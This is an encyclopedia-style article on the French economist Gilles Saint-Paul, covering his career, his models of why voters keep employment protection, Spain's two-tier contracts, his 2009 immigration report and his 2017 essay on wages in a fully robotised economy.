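# Gilles Saint-Paul: career and work, from labour reform to artificial intelligence

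## Education, academic posts and advisory roles

Gilles Saint-Paul is a French economist and a professor at the École normale supérieure and the Paris School of Economics. He works on unemployment, labour-market reform and the effect of new technology on wages. He became known for his theories of why European voters keep labour laws that many economists blame for high unemployment. In 2025 he published a paper on artificial intelligence and the market for mass-produced goods.

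Employment protection and political economy recur in most of Saint-Paul's writing. Employment protection means the laws and contract terms that make it costly or slow for a firm to dismiss a worker, such as severance pay or a long notice period. Political economy is the study of how voters, lobbies and governments choose economic policies, given who gains and loses.

A discussion paper is a research paper that its author circulates for comment before, or without, publication in a journal. Gilles Saint-Paul's page on IDEAS, an online index of economics research, dates the discussion paper "Secular Satiation" to 2017 and the journal version to four years later, in 2021. His 2025 paper on AI is also a discussion paper.

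### Education

Saint-Paul trained as an engineer before turning to economics. He graduated in 1985 from the École Polytechnique, one of France's most selective state schools, and in 1987 from the École des Ponts et Chaussées, the national school of civil engineering. He also took a master's degree in applied mathematics at Paris-Dauphine University. The French Académie des sciences gave him its L.E. Rivot Prize in 1985.

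From 1987 to 1990 he studied for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote a thesis titled *Essays on labor markets and macro-economic activity*. His advisers were Olivier Blanchard, a macroeconomist who had worked on European unemployment, and Michael Piore, a labour economist known for the idea that good and bad jobs form two separate markets. Saint-Paul worked on both subjects in his first decade of research, which included his 1996 book *Dual Labor Markets*.

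### Academic posts

The fullest list of his posts is in *Gilles Saint-Paul*, his entry on the website of Academia Europaea, a European academy of scholars. The table uses the dates from that entry.

| Years | Institution | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | DELTA and CERAS, two research centres in Paris | Researcher |
| 1995 and 2004 | MIT | Visiting associate professor |
| 1997–2000 | Universitat Pompeu Fabra, Barcelona | Professor |
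| 2000–2013 | Toulouse School of Economics | Professor, on leave 2006–2007 |
| 2006–2007 | Paris School of Economics | Professor |
| 2006–2007 | HEC, a business school near Paris | Part-time professor |
| 2007–2009 | Birkbeck College, London | Professor |
| 2010–2016 | IMT Lucca, Italy | Visiting professor |
| 2012–2022 | New York University Abu Dhabi | Global University Professor |
| 2013 to the present | École normale supérieure and Paris School of Economics | Professor |

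Some short accounts of his career are almost certainly wrong to place him at the Paris School of Economics continuously since 2006. A 2015 European Central Bank speaker's profile (ECB's *Gilles Saint-Paul*) also lists him in Paris only for 2006–2007 and then back in Toulouse. Documents from the time support this. His author page in a CESifo (2008) report on the European economy gives a Toulouse office address, and he signed a French government report from Toulouse in 2009. It remains unclear whether he left Toulouse for good in 2012, the year given in the ECB's profile, or in 2013, the year in the academy's list.

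Academia Europaea lists Saint-Paul's Abu Dhabi post as ending in 2022, but its accompanying biography still describes him as a visiting professor there. The biography seems to date from June 2023, so either he kept a looser tie after the main post ended or nobody updated it. The 2022 end date has better support. EconPapers' *Details about Gilles Saint-Paul*, last updated in April 2025, lists the Paris School of Economics as his only workplace, and IDEAS still listed Paris as his sole affiliation in July 2026.

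### CEPR, IZA and CESifo

Saint-Paul has belonged to three European research networks. Their members keep their university jobs and use the networks to circulate discussion papers, meet at conferences and write for policymakers.

Saint-Paul was already a fellow of the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) during his Barcelona years, and he later directed its labour programme, one of several that group fellows by field. According to CEPR's *Labour Markets*, the programme now covers subjects such as wage inequality, migration and technological change, and holds a yearly symposium for labour economists as well as conferences with central banks and international bodies.

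He took over the programme in 2001 and had probably stepped down by 2015. World Economics' *Gilles Saint-Paul*, an author biography on the journal's website, lists him as director. It also mentions a prize he won in 2007 and says he was visiting Birkbeck, which dates the text to between 2007 and 2009, so he led the programme for at least six years. The ECB's 2015 profile lists him as a research fellow and does not mention the directorship.

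Saint-Paul joined IZA, the Institute for the Study of Labor, as a research fellow in October 1999, according to IZA's *Gilles Saint-Paul*. IZA was a research institute in Bonn with a worldwide network of labour economists. He has published in its discussion paper series ever since, including the 2025 paper on AI. The Bonn institute is now in liquidation, and the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research runs the network and the paper series under the name IZA@LISER.

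Saint-Paul has been a fellow of the University of Munich's Center for Economic Studies, which is part of the CESifo group along with the ifo Institute, a forecasting and research body. His main work there was for the European Economic Advisory Group, a panel of economists who write an annual report on the European economy. According to European Sources Online, each report combines a growth forecast with chapters on current issues. Saint-Paul was an early member of the panel.

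Saint-Paul was a member of the European Economic Advisory Group at CESifo for much longer than the 2009–2011 chapters in his publication list might suggest. *The Members of the European Economic Advisory Group at CESifo 2005* (Calmfors, Corsetti and colleagues, 2005) lists him among that year's authors, and *Authors* (Calmfors, Corsetti and colleagues, 2012) still includes him, but the 2013 report does not. He also chaired the group at some point during this period, as an undated edition from IESE, a Spanish business school, lists him as chairman.

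The group's reports dealt with current issues. *The EEAG Report on the European Economy 2008* (Calmfors, Corsetti and colleagues, 2008) covered globalisation, European labour markets and policy against global warming. The 2009 report had chapters on private equity and on France. The next two dealt largely with the financial crisis and its aftermath, with chapters on Greece, Spain, bank regulation and a new crisis mechanism for the euro area. Readers cannot identify Saint-Paul's own contribution because the panel's members take collective responsibility for the whole report, as CESifo's *The Members of the European Economic Advisory Group* (2022) explains.

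### Advice to governments

Saint-Paul has been a consultant to the International Monetary Fund, the Spanish government and a Swedish parliamentary committee on labour-market policy. He has also advised three parts of the French state.

He was a scientific adviser to the environment ministry's economic studies directorate. IZA's profile of him lists the ministry as a client without giving a date, but it was written while he was still teaching in Toulouse, so at least some of the work came before 2013. He also sat on the Commission économique de la nation, an advisory body to the finance minister. This was an early appointment, which a World Economics biography written before his 2007 prize already describes in the past tense.

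The third body is the Conseil d'analyse économique, a council of economists under the prime minister. Its members are unpaid and come from different schools of thought, and their task is to present competing analyses to the government, according to the council's *Council of Economic Analysis*. Saint-Paul was a member by the time he was visiting Birkbeck in 2007–2009. He wrote the council's 2009 report on immigration and contributed a comment to its 2010 report on job mobility, *Les mobilités des salariés*.

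The immigration report, *Immigration, qualifications et marché du travail* (Saint-Paul, 2009), is the best record of what he told a French government. It was presented to Éric Besson, then the minister for immigration, on 27 May 2009. France had recently changed its rules so that firms could hire foreigners more easily in occupations with a "labour shortage", which officials listed region by region. Before that, officials had to check whether someone already in the French labour market could fill the job. Saint-Paul thought that filling shortages in this way mostly did not make sense.

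He started from a standard result about who gains from immigration. In a competitive market, each worker earns his or her marginal product, the extra output that one more worker adds. The first immigrant therefore earns exactly what he adds, and everyone else's total income stays the same. As more immigrants arrive and the stock of capital stays fixed, the wage falls. The owners of capital gain what native workers lose, plus a little more because later immigrants push down the pay of earlier ones. This extra amount is the net gain to natives as a group.

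Suppose, for illustration, that immigration adds 10% to the workforce and wages fall by 3%. Native workers then lose 3% of their pay to the owners of capital, while the net gain to natives is roughly half of 3% of 10%, or 0.15% of the native wage bill. Saint-Paul therefore treats the overall gain as modest and the redistribution as the serious matter. In principle the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but only if immigrants did not receive the compensation, and French and European social transfers also go to immigrants.

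Even the small gain depends on wages being free to fall. If a minimum wage prevents this, an inflow of low-skilled workers can raise unemployment instead, and natives may be worse off as a group after paying for the unemployment benefits.

Saint-Paul then questioned the idea of a shortage. He argued that if wages can move, employers who cannot find staff will offer more until they can. If they still cannot, some rigidity in the labour market is probably the cause, and the government would do better to remove it than to recruit abroad. The official indicator also measured difficulty in hiring, which is a poor guide to where an extra worker would add most to output.

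He saw two further risks. First, if the state admitted more workers whenever an occupation ran short of them, the shortage would not push up pay in that occupation. Second, the labour market would become more divided. France already had insiders, workers in protected jobs whose interests can differ from everyone else's, and outsiders, who were unemployed or in insecure work. Immigrants whose permits tied them to one trade and one region would become a third group, even less free to move than the outsiders.

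Saint-Paul offered ideas to pursue rather than firm recommendations. He suggested that the government first decide how many immigrants to admit, based on the long-run effect on the size and make-up of the population. It could then auction residence permits, or let people trade them, so that officials would no longer need to guess which occupations were short of staff. He also wanted France to rethink how it funds universities, since a country that can import graduates has less reason to train its own. He thought labour-market reform should be the first response to labour shortages and that immigration could be no more than a stopgap.

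The report appeared with two critical comments. Pierre Cahuc, another labour economist, shared the worry about managing shortages occupation by occupation but saw several limits to the auction scheme. Antoine Magnier went further, pointing out that the hiring indicator was only one of the criteria behind the list of occupations and that the main purpose of the new rules was to shift the balance of immigration towards work. The report's figures support his case, since only 7% of residence permits in 2005 went to people coming for professional reasons, against almost half for family reasons.

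Magnier also found the analysis too static, and he has a point. The argument about gains and losses holds capital fixed, even though the first piece of advice is that the government should think about the long run. Over time, firms can invest to match a larger workforce, which could undo much of the fall in wages and much of the gain to the owners of capital.

### Honours and *The Tyranny of Utility*

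In 2007 Saint-Paul won the Yrjö Jahnsson Award, which goes every two years to a European economist under 45 and is one of the continent's main economics prizes. In 2023 Academia Europaea elected him an ordinary member in its economics, business and management section.

Saint-Paul put *The Tyranny of Utility* (2011) first among the few publications he chose for the academy's website. Academia Europaea summarises the book as a warning about how paternalist governments can use behavioural social science, the research on how people misjudge their own interests, to limit individual freedom. Such research can give a government that aims to maximise welfare a reason to overrule people's choices for their own good.

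## Unemployment, two-tier contracts and the politics of labour reform

By the early 1990s, unemployment in Europe had been roughly 8–10% for twelve years and showed no clear sign of falling. Many economists blamed employment protection, high minimum wages and generous unemployment benefits. Bodies such as the OECD and the International Monetary Fund urged governments to cut these back, but governments rarely did. In *On the Political Economy of Labor Market Flexibility*, Saint-Paul (1993) considered 5% of national output a year a reasonable estimate of the loss to a country like France or Italy. Yet most of the rich countries he examined spent only around 1% of output on measures such as training and job placement. He concluded that lasting unemployment did not worry most voters much, since the unemployed are a minority whom people with jobs can outvote.

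Many governments instead allowed short-term contracts alongside the old permanent ones. This produced dual labour markets, split between protected permanent jobs and insecure temporary ones.

### Hiring and firing with two kinds of contract

A firm with unsteady sales has to think about the next slump when it hires. If dismissal is expensive, it hires fewer people in good times and dismisses fewer in bad times.

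In an illustrative example, a firm pays €30,000 a year for each worker. In a boom the tenth worker brings in €40,000, and each further worker brings in €1,000 less than the one before, so the twentieth just covers his wage. In a slump each worker brings in €10,000 less. If dismissal is free, the firm employs 20 people in a boom and 10 in a slump.

Now suppose that dismissing a worker costs €8,000. The firm looks two years ahead, and this year's boom is equally likely to be followed by another boom or a slump. An 18th worker would earn the firm €2,000 this year and another €2,000 if the boom continues. In a slump, he would cost the firm €8,000 whether it kept him or dismissed him. On average he would lose the firm €1,000, so it stops at 17. In a slump it keeps all 17, because even the least productive of them loses it €7,000, which is less than the cost of dismissing him.

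Then the government allows temporary contracts that firms can end at no cost. In the next boom the firm adds three temporary workers, and in the next slump it lets them go. As the seven permanent workers whose jobs lose money in a slump retire, the firm replaces them with temporary workers.

| Stage | Jobs in a boom | Jobs in a slump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent contracts only | 17 | 17 | 17 |
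| Soon after the reform | 20 | 17 | 18.5 |
| After the seven retire | 20 | 10 | 15 |

Employment jumps at first, then falls back, and it fluctuates more than before. Average employment ends up lower in this example, but it could end up higher with other numbers.

### Spain after 1984

Spain tried this on a larger scale than any other country in Europe. Its labour market had been fairly flexible under Franco, but in 1976 it introduced very large firing costs. Temporary contracts became legal in 1980, at first only for seasonal work and to replace absent staff. In 1984, with unemployment at about 22% by Saint-Paul's figure, the government allowed them for ordinary jobs. A firm could renew such a contract for up to three years and then had to make the worker permanent or let him go. Soon as many as 95% of new hires were temporary, and temporary workers made up about 30% of all employment.

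Saint-Paul studied the reform with Samuel Bentolila, a Spanish labour economist. Their paper *The Macroeconomic Impact of Flexible Labour Contracts* (1992) models a firm that gains access to contracts with low firing costs. The model predicts that employment will respond more strongly to booms and slumps, that the effects of each shock will fade sooner, and that employment will overshoot its long-run level when the new contracts become available.

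Bentolila and Saint-Paul then estimated labour demand, or how the number of people a firm employs depends on its circumstances. They used panel data, which followed the same large Spanish industrial firms over several years. The estimates fitted several of the predictions, and they singled out employment's stronger response to the business cycle. The evidence that the contracts had increased total employment was weaker, because Spain's employment boom coincided with a worldwide recovery and the country's entry into the European Economic Community. A year later, Saint-Paul wrote only of a presumption that the contracts explained part of the boom.

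Later work with more firms supports the finding about the cycle. Benito and Hernando (2008), in *Labour Demand, Flexible Contracts and Financial Factors*, studied 3,400 Spanish manufacturers between 1985 and 2001 and found that demand for temporary workers moved more with the cycle than demand for permanent workers, and adjusted faster. Aguirregabiria and Alonso-Borrego, in *Labor contracts and flexibility*, used data on 2,356 manufacturers from 1982 to 1993. Because the data covered years before and after the reform, they could estimate a model of hiring under both kinds of contract and use it to work out the reform's effect.

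Saint-Paul collected six years of this research in *Dual Labor Markets* (1996). Earlier economists had mostly linked the split between good and bad jobs to discrimination, poverty and welfare. Saint-Paul asked how it affects the level and persistence of unemployment, real wages and workers' skills across the economy. He also asked which labour reforms voters would accept.

### Why employed voters accept reform for new hires only

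The 1993 paper has the simplest version of his answer. Lower firing costs raise both the rate at which workers lose jobs and the rate at which the unemployed find them. Saint-Paul assumes that each further increase in job losses brings a smaller gain in hiring. Under that assumption, employed workers always lose from a reform that covers everyone. They face the higher risk of dismissal immediately, while easier hiring helps them only if they lose their jobs.

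A second illustration shows the difference a two-tier reform makes. Suppose the reform raises the yearly rate of job loss from 10% to 20% and the rate of finding work from 50% to 90%. Retirement and discounting together reduce the value of future earnings by 10% a year, as in Saint-Paul's simulations, and the unemployed have no income. The table gives each person's expected lifetime earnings as a share of what they would earn if they were never out of work.

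| Voter | No reform | Reform for everyone | Reform for new contracts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed, on an old contract | 85.7% | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Unemployed | 71.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The unemployed gain from both the general reform and the two-tier one. The employed oppose the general reform but favour the two-tier one, because they keep their existing protection and would find a new job faster if they needed one. Firms have no vote in the model.

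This agreement may not last. No firm offers the old contract any more, so the number of its holders shrinks through retirements and dismissals. Once they become a minority, the unemployed and temporary workers can vote to abolish their remaining protection. If the insiders foresee this, they may reject the first step.

Insiders are most likely to oppose a two-tier reform where protection is already strong, since people who hardly ever lose their jobs gain little from faster hiring. In Saint-Paul's numerical example, the reform passes only if the initial yearly firing rate is between 0.18 and 0.43, so a very rigid labour market can be unable to adopt it. If insiders did not fear the second step, the reform would pass at any rate from zero to 2.

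A rule that temporary workers must eventually become permanent, like Spain's three-year limit, keeps adding protected workers and so delays the loss of their majority. It also gives temporary workers who expect a permanent contract soon a reason to defend its protections.

Saint-Paul tested the idea that voters care about unemployment mainly when their own jobs are at risk. He used 176 election results from OECD countries between 1960 and 1990 to examine whether governments did worse when unemployment was high or when it was rising. The rise mattered, but the level had practically no effect. Surveys of life satisfaction gave more mixed results. Rising unemployment went with lower satisfaction in France, Italy, Germany and Denmark, but in Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands the level mattered instead.

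In one of two comments published with the paper, the economist Andrew Atkeson objected that Saint-Paul had left out who pays the firing cost. He argued that if workers pay it, for example through lower wages, then both the employed and the unemployed gain from abolishing it, and there is no conflict to explain. Saint-Paul answered that workers can push some of the cost onto the owners of firms, and that protection can still help the employed and hurt the unemployed by slowing turnover. This is plausible, but the 1993 model cannot settle the question because it holds wages fixed.

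Robert Solow thought Spain was a very favourable case for the theory. He pointed to US airlines, where the pilots' union had opposed two-tier pay because it feared that low-paid newcomers would eventually control the union. United and American later agreed to two-tier systems, but with a date for phasing them out. Saint-Paul describes the same fear, and the outcome was a return to a single protected tier.

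### Rents, and how protection creates its own defenders

The assumption of fixed wages also did not explain why workers want job protection so much. Saint-Paul later attributed this to rents. A worker's rent is the difference between what he gets from his job and what he could expect if he lost it. The larger the rent, the more he will give up to keep it. In a perfectly competitive labour market he could find an equally good job at once, so the rent would be zero and nobody would vote for job protection.

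In *The Political Economy of Labour Market Institutions* (2000), Saint-Paul argues that workers who are too scattered to form a strong union can still vote for rules that raise wages above the market level. The whole country then works rather like one large union. He calls this the political insider mechanism. *Toward a theory of labor market institutions* (1999), adapted from the book's introduction, summarises the argument.

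Saint-Paul thinks skilled workers mostly pay for the higher wages, because their own productivity falls when firms employ fewer of the less-skilled people who work with them. He doubts that the owners of capital can pay for long, since they invest less until their return recovers. The unemployed lose as well. Some skilled workers nevertheless support the rules, because less-skilled workers who earn decent wages have less reason to vote for high taxes on the skilled. The coalition behind the rules is therefore made up of employed people in the middle of the income distribution, and excludes the unemployed, the very poor and the most skilled.

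Support for rents is stronger where workers seldom lose their jobs and where higher pay eliminates few jobs. Rents make workers want employment protection, and protection makes them less afraid of losing their own jobs because of high wages. Saint-Paul uses this to explain why the rules tend to occur together, and why Europe has so many of them and the United States so few. He admits that unemployment benefits fit less well, because they help the people who lose from the other rules.

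Once employment protection exists, it keeps some people in jobs that would otherwise have disappeared. These workers defend the protection because they would lose their jobs at once without it. Saint-Paul calls this the constituency effect. A majority may also vote against a reform that would put only a few people out of work, if nobody knows which people. A rule that the newest workers must be dismissed first could win over long-serving workers, because they would know they were safe.

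In *The Rise and Persistence of Rigidities* (1997), Saint-Paul applied this argument to Europe's history. Post-war reconstruction made workers scarce, which let insiders win high rents and then vote for laws to protect them. Rents began to fall in the late 1970s, but the laws stayed because workers in low-productivity industries had come to depend on them. His account implies that a country can keep a law its voters would no longer introduce.

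### The 2002 model

*The Political Economy of Employment Protection* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2002) adds economic growth to the analysis. The assumptions and proofs below come from the 1999 working paper.

In the model, the best available technology improves at a constant rate. Each firm hires one worker and keeps the technology of the year in which it opened. Wages rise with the rest of the economy, so every job eventually becomes unprofitable. The firm then closes and pays a firing cost, and the worker becomes unemployed. A higher firing cost delays closure and so keeps people in outdated jobs for longer, which lowers average productivity and therefore wages. Workers receive a fixed share of the value of what their job will produce, on top of what they could expect if unemployed. This share measures their bargaining power and determines their rent. Everyone votes once on the level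 of the firing cost.

The main result is a simple condition. Write φ for the workers' share, g for the growth rate and r for the interest rate. A country with no firing costs will keep it that way if, and only if,

φ ≤ g / r.

With growth of 2% and an interest rate of 5%, the threshold is 0.4. If workers have a larger share than this, they will vote for at least some protection. Workers lose more from protection when growth is fast, because a worker in an old job falls further behind each year. A high interest rate makes workers give more weight to the job they have now than to better-paid ones they might find later.

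Support also depends on the age of the job. The unemployed want no firing costs. Workers in older jobs generally want more protection than those in new ones, because they are closer to dismissal. The exception is what Saint-Paul calls the "lost generation", people who are just about to lose their jobs. They would support either a higher firing cost that saves the job or a lower one that makes the next job easier to find. Because this group can side with either camp, majority votes can cycle between options without settling on one, and Saint-Paul proves only that a positive firing cost can survive a vote against small changes.

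His simulations use realistic values but do not model any particular country. Raising the workers' share by ten percentage points makes jobs last about five years longer, while one extra percentage point of growth shortens them by about ten years. Firing costs make spells of unemployment longer, yet in these simulations they reduce the unemployment rate because fewer people lose their jobs.

The published article adds that existing protection increases support for itself by keeping more workers in old jobs. Protection also lets workers invest in skills useful only in their present job. Rents and protection can then reinforce each other, so two otherwise identical countries may end up with very different laws.

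Some evidence supports this way of thinking. In *Understanding Labour Market Institutions*, Saint-Paul found that governments cut employment protection more easily when people with jobs were more exposed to unemployment. This suggests that a threat to the employed may help reform, but the 2002 model and the constituency effect both favour reform in good times, when fewer people hold outdated jobs.

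### Can a reform leave nobody worse off?

When Saint-Paul presented his 1993 paper, the economist David Romer asked why reform should be so hard. If unemployment really costs 5% of output a year, a government should be able to share out the gains from reform so that most voters are better off. Two-tier contracts do this only in part, because they satisfy the insiders but the firms that already employ them bear the cost and would vote against the reform if they could.

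Saint-Paul returned to the problem of who loses from reform in *Pareto-improving structural reforms*, a 2018 discussion paper that the *Journal of Economic Theory* published in 2021. A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. This is a much stricter test than winning a majority, and the two-tier reform in his earlier work fails it because those firms end up worse off.

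### How much of the unemployment do the rules explain?

In 2000, Olivier Blanchard, who had advised Saint-Paul, and Justin Wolfers published an account of European unemployment that gave institutions a smaller part. Many of Europe's labour rules already existed in the 1960s, when unemployment was low, so the rules alone cannot explain why it rose. They started from economic shocks, including slower productivity growth and higher real interest rates, and used institutions to help explain why similar shocks did more lasting damage in some countries than in others.

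This is probably the better explanation for the rise in unemployment. Saint-Paul wrote in 1993 that it was far from clear that firing costs were a main cause, and his history of Spain includes oil shocks, a recession and heavy job losses in farming. This does not undermine his theory of politics, which is meant to explain why voters keep the rules. They may do so whether or not the rules cause most of the unemployment.

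The recession that began in 2008 allowed a more direct comparison between France and Spain, which had both promoted temporary contracts. According to *Two-Tier Labor Markets in a Deep Recession*, about a third of Spanish employees had such contracts until shortly before the recession, compared with just under 15% in France. Spanish unemployment rose from 8% in 2007 to about 21% a few years later, a far larger rise than in France. In later work, the same researchers attributed up to 45% of the difference to Spain's larger gap in protection between permanent and temporary workers. This finding fits the wider swings that Bentolila and Saint-Paul had predicted.

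Saint-Paul's political forecast was less accurate. In 1993 he speculated that Spain was close to the point when temporary workers and the unemployed could push through a more flexible system for everyone. Spain cut dismissal costs for some permanent contracts in 1997, but the two tiers remained for decades.

Spain finally restricted temporary contracts in a reform of December 2021, but left the cost of dismissing permanent workers unchanged. According to its labour force survey, the temporary share of employees fell from about a quarter in 2021 to around 16% in 2024. Part of this fall is a change of label, since seasonal workers with a lasting contract count as permanent even though they work only some months of the year. The government had agreed the reform with employers and unions, and the unions had wanted to get rid of temporary contracts since 1984.

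## Technical progress, wages and the robot scenarios of 2017

Saint-Paul's work on labour reform is about who gains and loses when a government changes the rules. In the late 1990s he began to ask the same question about new technology. He has explained his reasons only for individual papers. Bentolila and Saint-Paul wrote *Explaining Movements in the Labor Share* (1999) because they wanted to understand the causes of European unemployment. In *On the Distribution of Income and Worker Assignment under Intra-Firm Spillovers* (1999), Saint-Paul wrote that he had originally wanted to understand how information technology affects incomes. Inequality had been rising in the United States since the early 1970s, and economists were studying computers as one possible cause.

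The first interest appears to have led to the second, judging from the order of his papers and the question they share. He also kept working on labour reform, and IDEAS lists papers by him on both subjects well into the 2010s.

### Do machines need workers?

The labour share is the part of national income, or of an industry's income, that goes to workers. Bentolila and Saint-Paul showed that, under standard assumptions, it depends only on how much capital an industry uses for each unit of output. In one common case the relationship is

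s = 1 − (Ak)^ε.

Here s is the labour share, k is the ratio of capital to output and A measures the productivity of capital. The number ε is positive if firms can easily replace workers with machines and negative if they cannot. If the labour share is two thirds and k rises by 10%, the share rises to about 70% when ε is −1 and falls to about 65% when ε is 0.5.

The 1999 version used data on 14 industries in 14 rich countries from 1973 to 1993. The labour share rose with the ratio of capital to output, k, in 11 of the 14 industries, which suggests that machines mostly complemented workers. The evidence was weaker when the calculation included estimated earnings of the self-employed. The version Bentolila and Saint-Paul published in 2003 covers 13 industries in 12 countries from 1972 to 1993, and again links the labour share mainly to k.

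They also studied why wages in Germany and the United States moved out of line with what workers would produce at full employment. Hiring and firing costs explained more of this than technical progress, which explained little. The swings were larger in Germany, where employment protection was stricter.

### Information technology and top incomes

In the 1990s some economists feared a "winner-takes-all" society, in which technology lets the best performers serve a whole market and pushes slightly less talented people into badly paid jobs. Saint-Paul took a milder view in *On the Distribution of Income and Worker Assignment under Intrafirm Spillovers* (2001), the published version of his 1999 paper. Workers in his model have two skills, productivity and creativity. Creative workers have ideas that can raise the output of everyone in the firm, but each firm uses only the best idea. Better information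 technology lets an idea reach more people.

In a firm of 20 people, an idea that raises everyone's output by 1% is worth a fifth of one worker's output. In a firm of 200 it is worth two workers' output, so the most creative workers are paid more. But as firms grow further, several highly creative people end up in the same firm and compete with each other, which lowers the reward for creativity. Inequality therefore rises and then falls, and the poorest workers cannot lose. The 1999 version includes a warning that their real wages could fall if the model had more than one good.

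*Information Technology and the Knowledge Elites* (Saint-Paul, 2001) puts the losers higher up the income scale. People in this model improve their skills by buying knowledge from someone more able. When technology lets each seller serve more buyers, the best sellers take more of the market. Weaker sellers have to move to jobs that need less knowledge, and their pay falls. The least skilled never sold knowledge, so they only gain from its lower price.

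Saint-Paul then wrote *Innovation and Inequality* (2008), a book that brings together the main ways innovation affects pay. According to its publisher, it covers the rise of superstars and the conditions under which progress that favours skilled workers can cut the wages of the least skilled. Those wages need not fall, since a tool that makes engineers more productive often makes the people who work with them more valuable too. Machines that do low-skilled work themselves are the greater danger, because they affect wages much as an influx of low-skilled workers would. *Book Reviews* (2010), in the *Journal of Economics*, notes that the book uses mathematical models where many others keep to general discussion or policy.

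### Why progress has raised wages so far

In these models, technology hurts some workers and helps others. In *Robots*, Saint-Paul (2017) asked what would happen if technology could replace all workers. He presented the essay at a conference in March 2017 and published it in *Archives de philosophie du droit*, a French journal of legal philosophy.

He begins with the case for optimism. Since the Industrial Revolution, people who predicted the end of work have always been wrong. Workers who lost their jobs to machines eventually moved to growing industries, and everyone gained from cheaper and newer products. People work fewer hours than they used to, which he regards as a normal result of being richer.

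Recent decades look worse for some workers. Saint-Paul cites US figures from the economists David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Melissa Kearney. Between 1963 and 2005, real wages rose by 59% for educated workers but only 2.6% for the least educated. The hourly wage of the least educated fell by 20% from 1979 to 1995, erasing all their gains since 1963. Their pay has risen again since 1995, but more slowly than that of educated workers.

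Saint-Paul still saw some grounds for optimism. Computers had mainly taken over routine tasks, which include much of accounting as well as low-skilled work. Plumbing, gardening and furniture removal are hard to automate, so less-skilled workers could move into such jobs. More people could also learn the skills the new technology required, and inequality would then stop rising and eventually fall.

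This argument fails if machines can learn to do non-routine work too, and Saint-Paul thought recent progress suggested they could. In 2004 the best driverless vehicle in a long desert race covered less than a tenth of the course. Six years later, Google's cars were driving in Californian motorway traffic. Firms can also redesign a job to suit a machine. Amazon's Kiva robots carry a whole set of shelves to a packer instead of picking individual products from it, which turns an awkward task into a routine one.

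### When the price of a robot sets the wage

Saint-Paul then supposes that robots can do every kind of work. People may still have jobs, but no firm will pay a worker more than a robot costs for the same work. If wages were lower than that, firms would hire people instead of robots until pay rose. The wage therefore equals the cost of maintaining and financing the robot.

If a robot costs €200 a month and does the work of one full-time employee, the employee earns €200. If an improved robot does twice as much at the same cost, the wage falls to €100.

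In today's economy, a firm such as Amazon has to hire workers to expand. When many firms do so at once, they bid up wages, and this is how workers share in growth. In the robot economy, Amazon buys more robots instead, so total output can grow year after year while the wage stays at €200.

Some innovations would still raise wages. If someone invents a more valuable smartphone, moving a box of smartphones becomes worth more, whether a person or a robot does it. Saint-Paul argues that the wage and the return on the robot then rise together. This fits his rule only if the robot also becomes more expensive to use, for example because investors expect a higher return on the money invested in it.

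Savings could also offset the loss. Better robots raise the return on workers' savings, so people can earn less and still be better off over their whole lives. This is more likely if they save much of their income. In the €200 example, halving the wage costs a worker €1,200 a year. If the return on savings rises by three percentage points, the worker needs €40,000 in savings to make up for this, almost 17 years' pay at the old wage. The offset would therefore mainly help people who had saved while wages were higher.

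### Would new tasks keep wages up?

Many economists would object that technology also creates work. People today do many jobs that did not exist two centuries ago. As long as new tasks keep appearing that only people can do, labour stays scarce and wages can rise as firms invest.

Saint-Paul answers that robots could do the new tasks too, leaving displaced workers with no other work to move into. This answer relies on his assumption without supporting it. If even a few essential tasks remain that only people can do, firms must still compete for workers when they expand. His own example includes such a task, since in 2017 a person still had to take the product from Kiva's shelf and pack it.

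Autor and Kausik (2026) offer a different reason for optimism, arguing that automation can raise wages even while it lowers the labour share. If the share falls from 65% to 60% but output per worker rises by 10%, the average wage goes up by about 1.5%. They estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries the labour share is above the level that maximises wages, so more automation should raise pay there.

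Their argument does not extend to Saint-Paul's robot economy, where the labour share would eventually be close to zero. Once the share is below the level that maximises wages, a further fall lowers them. Both they and Saint-Paul could be right if automation raises wages for a time and then lowers them when it is nearly complete.

### Growth on robots alone

Economists usually argue that a country cannot keep growing just by adding machines. It has a limited number of workers, so each extra machine adds less output than the one before, and lasting growth depends on new inventions. Robots would remove this limit. A firm with twice as many machines and twice as many robots to run them could produce twice as much without inventing anything.

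Saint-Paul sees two obstacles. The first is that workers provide much of the money for investment by saving for retirement and emergencies. If wages stagnate, so do these savings, and the number of robots cannot keep growing. Robot owners could invest their own profits instead, but this might take a very long time to matter. If income from robots starts at 1% of total wages and grows by 4% a year, it takes about 117 years to equal wages.

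The second obstacle is that a small group of owners cannot consume everything the robots could make. If they expect to have everything they want, they have little reason to save and build more robots. Saint-Paul later developed the problem of lost demand into a formal model.

Giving workers part of the income from robots could speed up growth if they save more of it than the owners would. If the owners would save more, taxing them slows growth. Most people alive at the time of the tax would still be better off, but their distant descendants would gain more if the tax were low.

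### Six scenarios

Saint-Paul asks what might happen if robots could do all work, not what should happen. His scenarios are conditional, not forecasts. CNRS News' *A World Without Work* (2018), an article based on an interview with him, places them about 150 years in the future. The essay's text gives six scenarios, but its abstract gives five, leaving out the one about rentiers, people who live off what they own. A summary by the Paris School of Economics also gives six, three with redistribution and three without.

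In the welfare-state scenario, voters tax the owners of capital and robots and live on the proceeds. The unemployed were a minority in Saint-Paul's models of labour reform, but here most people earn little from work and can outvote the owners. They choose the tax rate that raises the most money. The owners' best defence is to move their factories to a country with lower taxes, which they can do because factories without workers do not need to be near a labour force.

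Owners might instead pay people directly in return for political support, as rich families did in ancient Rome. Once they had everything they wanted, they could spend their spare money on gaining influence and preventing higher taxes. This clientelism depends on ordinary people having some political power, so an oligarchy that does not need their support might pay them nothing. In a happier outcome, the owners might buy lasting social peace by giving everyone enough robots to live on.

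The neo-Fordist scenario takes its name from Henry Ford, who thought that well-paid workers would buy his cars. In this scenario, large firms keep people in well-paid jobs that serve little purpose, so that robot-made goods have enough buyers. In the CNRS interview, Saint-Paul illustrates such jobs with irrelevant PowerPoint presentations and long, pointless meetings. But a firm with 1% of the consumer market gets back only about one cent of each extra euro it pays in wages. A new competitor could pay the low market wage, sell to other firms' well-paid staff and undercut everyone. Saint-Paul therefore thinks the system could last only if a few large firms acted together. He found this fairly plausible because Microsoft, Apple, Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated the digital economy.

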